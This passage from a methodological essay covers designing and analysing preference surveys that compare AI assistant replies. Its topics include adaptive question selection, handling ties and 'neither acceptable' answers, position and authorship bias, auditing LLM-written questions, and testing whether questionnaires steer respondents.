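| 5–14 | Adaptive pairs with the highest expected information gain | Estimates of this person's partworths |
| 15–18 | The four opening pairs again, two unchanged and two reworded | How stable the answers are, and how much they depend on wording |
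| 19–24 | Six pairs that the researcher drew at random before the study, the same for everyone | A test of the predictions, and a fair comparison between groups |

This split is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it against others. A developer who wants to personalise an assistant might use more adaptive questions, while one who wants to know the public's average view might use more randomly chosen ones.

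The opening block is the best-supported part of the design, as it meets Danaf and colleagues' condition that the start of the interview not depend on the respondent's preferences. The analyst must also keep every answer that influenced later questions. The last six answers didn't influence any, so she can safely set them aside to test predictions.

Questions 15 to 18 repeat opening pairs, and a computer picks at random which two to reword. If people give the same answer as before to 82% of the unchanged pairs and 74% of the reworded ones, the new wording accounts for about 8 percentage points of the inconsistency. Repeating adaptive questions would be less useful, because many of them are close choices, which people answer least consistently anyway.

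Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both kinds of check, because unstable answers to identical items suggest non-attitudes, while unstable answers to reworded items suggest constructed preferences. They think even a small set of repeated items can be useful, but don't say how small. Two unchanged pairs are too few to judge an individual, since a person who answers at random will match both earlier answers a quarter of the time. The researcher should use them to estimate the consistency of the whole group instead. Respondents may also remember their earlier answers, so repeating the questions on another day would be a harder test.

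### Finding and defining the attributes

Consistency checks can't reveal that someone has misunderstood an attribute or that the list of attributes is missing something people care about, so the researcher needs to talk to people before writing the questions.

In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) studied lifestyle programmes for people with type 2 diabetes. They chose five attributes after reading earlier research, interviewing three experts and holding four focus groups with 24 patients. They then tried out the questionnaire on 20 people, three of whom thought aloud while answering. In the toothache study, interviews like these might reveal that people want the assistant to ask about their other medicines. Consulting patients is good practice, but the diabetes study did not test whether a list of attributes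 drawn up without them would have given different results.

Definitions should describe what a reply contains without saying why it might be good. "The reply lists signs of an overdose" is better than "The reply helps to keep you safe". All raters should see the same definitions. *Preventing rheumatoid arthritis*, a study of preventive treatments, gave all respondents the same written and video instructions and let them replay the part about any attribute during the survey. Experiments on wording give a reason to take this care, but they don't show that any particular definition is neutral.

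### "No preference" and "neither is acceptable"

A respondent who must pick one of two replies can't say that she doesn't mind which she gets, or that she dislikes both. These are different answers, so the analyst should record them separately.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) includes the second answer in the response model by adding an option to reject everything. If the replies have utilities u_A and u_B, and c is the threshold for an acceptable reply to that prompt, then

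P(A) = e^(u_A)/(e^(u_A) + e^(u_B) + e^c).

Suppose two respondents both give reply A a utility of 2 and reply B a utility of 1. The first has a threshold of 0 and picks A 67% of the time, B 24% and neither 9%. The second has a threshold of 3 and picks A 24% of the time, B 9% and neither 67%. If they had to choose A or B, both would pick A 73% of the time, and the developer wouldn't learn that the second respondent usually finds both replies unacceptable.

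Developers don't always keep this information. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, raters could say that neither reply was valid but could not declare a tie. The researchers removed every comparison in which at least one rater had rejected both replies. That may be sensible for training a reward model, but a study of preferences that did the same would lose the cases where people wanted something that neither reply offered.

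Ties are common when people may declare them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. The median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of models with enough data, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. An adaptive questionnaire often selects close pairs, so it may get many ties. The results also depend on how an analyst counts them. If 40% of people prefer reply A, 20% prefer B and 40% have no preference, A's share is 67% without the ties but 60% if each tie counts as half a vote. Reporting all three percentages is clearer.

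However, people may use these answers to avoid a difficult choice. Veldwijk and colleagues had 781 patients make nine choices with a "none" option and nine without it. More than a fifth chose "none" every time it was available. Patients with less education chose it more often, and so did those who were given it in the first half of the questionnaire rather than the second.

Veldwijk and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to choose first and then letting them opt out. A review of health-screening studies, *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, strongly recommends this format because people may otherwise avoid weighing the options. The evidence is indirect, since Veldwijk and colleagues compared separate blocks of questions and did not test the two-step format itself. In the toothache study, the respondent could pick a reply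 and then say whether she really prefers it, has no real preference, or finds neither acceptable.

Raters can also judge each reply separately. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each set. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two replies. Chua and colleagues take this to mean that several cultural or practical points of view can be valid at once. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would have given the same result for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure does show how much a forced choice would have left out, since people often found more than one reply acceptable.

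### Position, authorship and repetition

The program should randomly decide which reply comes first, separately for each question. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) did this and told annotators not to assume that the label "A" always meant the same model. The analyst should then check each part of the data for a remaining lean toward the first or second reply. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first reply much better) to 3 (second reply much better). For programming questions it was −0.128, a small lean toward the first reply that was not visible in the overall average. Wang and colleagues point out that such a lean can also arise if better models happen to appear first more often.

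Respondents also shouldn't know which model wrote a reply. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, randomly told people that a physician or a chatbot had written an answer to a patient's question. Of the 1,454 people in the analysis, those who believed a physician had written the answer rated its empathy about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale, whoever had written it. They also rated its quality higher and trusted it more. The researchers had excluded people who misremembered the supposed author, and the groups told "physician" ended up twice as large as those told "chatbot", so the exclusions may have affected the comparison. But participants in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* also considered advice less reliable and less empathic with an AI label than with a human one, though equally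 easy to understand.

All raters in the toothache study can know that an AI wrote the replies, because that is true of both options. The researcher should hide the names of the company and the model, and which reply is the current default. The evidence on human and AI labels supports this, although it doesn't show how much a brand name would affect ratings.

She can also limit how often the program returns to one attribute, for example to two consecutive questions in which only the warning differs. This is only a precaution, because repeated questions might make an attribute seem more important, but nobody has tested this in adaptive questionnaires. With the limit, the answers provide somewhat less information because the program sometimes has to ask its second-best question, but like the rest of the selection rule, the limit doesn't bias the posterior.

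### If a language model words the questions

With only 32 possible replies, the researcher can have a language model write them all in advance, then read each one herself. The software in *From Prompts to Preferences* lets a researcher write the basic instructions, inspect the resulting texts and replace any that are unsuitable. It then saves the texts with the instructions that produced them, so that others can check the wording later. The researcher should also look for differences that aren't on her list, such as warnings that sound sterner in the general replies than in the direct ones.

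If the model has to write questions during the interview, the researcher can restrict it to approved templates, such as "Which reply would you rather receive?" Otherwise, people who don't know the respondents' estimated preferences should audit a sample of the questions, checking whether the wording is slanted and whether it differs between respondents classified as cautious and those classified as frank.

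People should do at least part of this audit. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (Adhikari, Weber and colleagues, 2025), 238 Americans rated questions about political trust for clarity, bias, relevance and specificity. GPT-4o had written the questions and then revised them after interviewing simulated respondents. The researchers concluded that the model was good at writing questions but weak at testing them. One original statement was that the US Congress acts in citizens' best interests. The model called this too general and suggested that Congress "consistently prioritizes citizens' best interests over political agendas". Someone could agree with the first and reject the second, so the revision would have changed what the survey measured.

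### Measuring the influence that remains

These precautions may not be enough, so the study should also test for steering. Every respondent answers 24 questions, and the last six are the same for everyone. The researcher randomly assigns each respondent to one of three groups, which differ only in questions 5 to 14. One group gets adaptive questions, another gets randomly chosen questions, and the third gets a fixed list that covers the attributes evenly.

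The analyst uses each person's first 18 answers to predict their last six, with the same prior and response model for every group. If the predictions are more accurate for the adaptive group, the adaptive questions were more efficient. The analyst then compares the groups' average answers to the last six questions. The groups had the same preferences at the start, apart from chance differences, so a difference beyond chance in these averages shows that the ten middle questions influenced people.

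Accurate predictions don't show that a questionnaire has avoided steering its raters, because a program can also improve its predictions by making people more predictable. In the GATE study, Li and colleagues mentioned this risk and checked whether the AI's questions had changed people's later answers. For each final question, they plotted the share of people who said yes after an AI interview against the share among people who had written a paragraph about their preferences. They saw no shift. But with 20 to 30 paragraph writers per topic, the margin of error for a single question was about 20 percentage points in that group alone, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Writing the paragraph may also have influenced people's answers.

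### A worked comparison

The results in this table are invented. Each group has 400 people. The second row is about one of the final questions, which offers a choice between two direct replies, only one of which has a warning.

| Invented results | Adaptive | Random | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers predicted correctly | 74% | 70% | 71% |
| Chose the reply with a warning | 62% | 55% | 56% |

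The adaptive group chose the warning 7 points more often than the random group. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.55 × 0.45/400) = 0.035,

or 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is 7 ± 6.8 points, which runs from 0.2 to 13.8. The adaptive questions probably moved people toward the warning, but the effect could be tiny or large enough to change a developer's decision.

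The adaptive group was 4 points more accurate. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for this difference is 1.2 to 6.8 points. In this example, the adaptive questionnaire was more efficient and probably also steered people.

Suppose instead that the groups had differed by only 2 points in how often they chose the warning. The interval would have run from about −5 to 9 points, so the researcher couldn't have concluded that the questionnaire was harmless. She should decide in advance how large an influence would matter. To estimate the difference to within 3 points, she would need about 2,100 people in each group. She should also choose her main comparison in advance. If she ran six independent tests at the 5% level, she would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the questionnaire had no influence.

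An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. If adaptive questions make frank people less likely to choose warnings and cautious people more likely to, the average may stay the same. The analyst can look for this by splitting each group according to its answers to the four opening questions, which came before the questionnaires diverged.

A difference between the groups doesn't show which group's answers are closer to what people want, because random and fixed questions can influence people too. The researcher could add a group that answers only the six final questions, and another in which each person gets the ten questions the program chose for someone else.

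A study with an AI interviewer needs a further control group that talks to the AI about an unrelated subject. For *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans gave their views before and after talking to one of six language models. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss a policy topic and the rest to discuss travel. Half of the 12 policy topics were about how chatbots should behave, so just using a chatbot could have changed people's views. The travel conversations let the researchers separate that effect from the effect of discussing the topic.

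### Informing or steering

Some influence is desirable. A respondent can't properly judge a reply about painkillers without knowing whether the number of tablets it gives is correct, so the researcher can have a pharmacist check the number and tell every respondent the result. Other facts are harder to handle. Telling respondents that an overdose can damage the liver before any symptoms appear makes a warning seem more important, while telling them that most people with toothache stay well within the limit makes it seem less important, even if both are true. Leaving out both facts isn't neutral either, because respondents will then rely on whatever they happen to know.

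When a question has a correct answer, researchers can test whether information helps or misleads raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), ten separate groups judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of a second AI's fact-check. The main analysis covered 280 sentences that the fact-checking AI was unsure about.

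When the AI fact-checker's verdict was right, showing raters search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64% with this help and 62% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. In a later round with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full fact-check with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate overall.

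Other studies found similar overreliance. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to difficult questions, with explanations. Accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions rather than because they caught the model's mistakes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an explanation from a language model made people accept more AI answers and notice fewer errors than when they had only the source document.

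For factual matters, then, giving raters sources is safer than giving them an AI's verdict. Similarly, *HelpSteer3-Preference* let raters search the web but not use language models. However, these experiments can't show which facts to include in a study of preferences. Researchers have no answer key for whether a reply should include a warning, so they can't use accuracy to tell whether a fact informed raters or steered them.

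### Considered judgements and first reactions

One response is to judge how people change their minds, not which way they move. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its views, reads balanced materials, talks in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can accept this process without agreeing on the right conclusion. Participants learn facts, meet opposing views, and change their minds for reasons they endorse. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some support, as it found signs that participants' changes of opinion after deliberation reflect well-reasoned arguments they had taken up.

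Hewitt and colleagues judged the influence of language models against earlier deliberative polls. Across questions, conversations with the models tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as deliberation had, while conversations about travel did not. But opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations with the models, whereas they had moved closer together in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar shifts don't prove people changed their minds in the same way.

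Deliberation can reveal conditions that a quick choice would miss. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses, but were open to these if the agent offered safeguards such as asking for approval before completing an action.

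Still, someone has to choose the materials and the experts. Outside organisations checked the briefing for balance, but companies that develop or use AI agents collaborated on the forum. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab found that participants viewed AI more positively after an earlier forum on chatbots. A control group in each country helped to show that deliberation caused the change, but not whether different, equally accurate materials would have had the same effect.

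First reactions have the advantage of being closer to how people use an assistant. Someone with toothache reads the reply without a briefing or a discussion group. If she finds it confusing or patronising, that matters even if she would approve of it after an hour's debate. The views a few hundred people reach after deliberation may also differ from those of the millions who will use the assistant. But people giving first reactions can favour a reply because it is long or flattering, and a user in pain may not think about a danger she has never heard of.

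First reactions are a better guide to preferences about tone and layout, while considered judgements are better for setting rules about serious risks, such as whether the assistant may ever leave out an overdose warning. Researchers can collect both by asking people to choose before and after they read the facts, though the first answer may anchor the second.

The researcher can also measure how much her choice of facts affects the answers. Two experts who disagree about warnings could each write a short, accurate fact sheet, and a computer could randomly assign one to each respondent. If 60% want the warning with either sheet, the result doesn't depend on which expert chose the facts. If 75% want it with one sheet and 45% with the other, reporting only the 60% average would mislead the developer, who should see both figures and both fact sheets.
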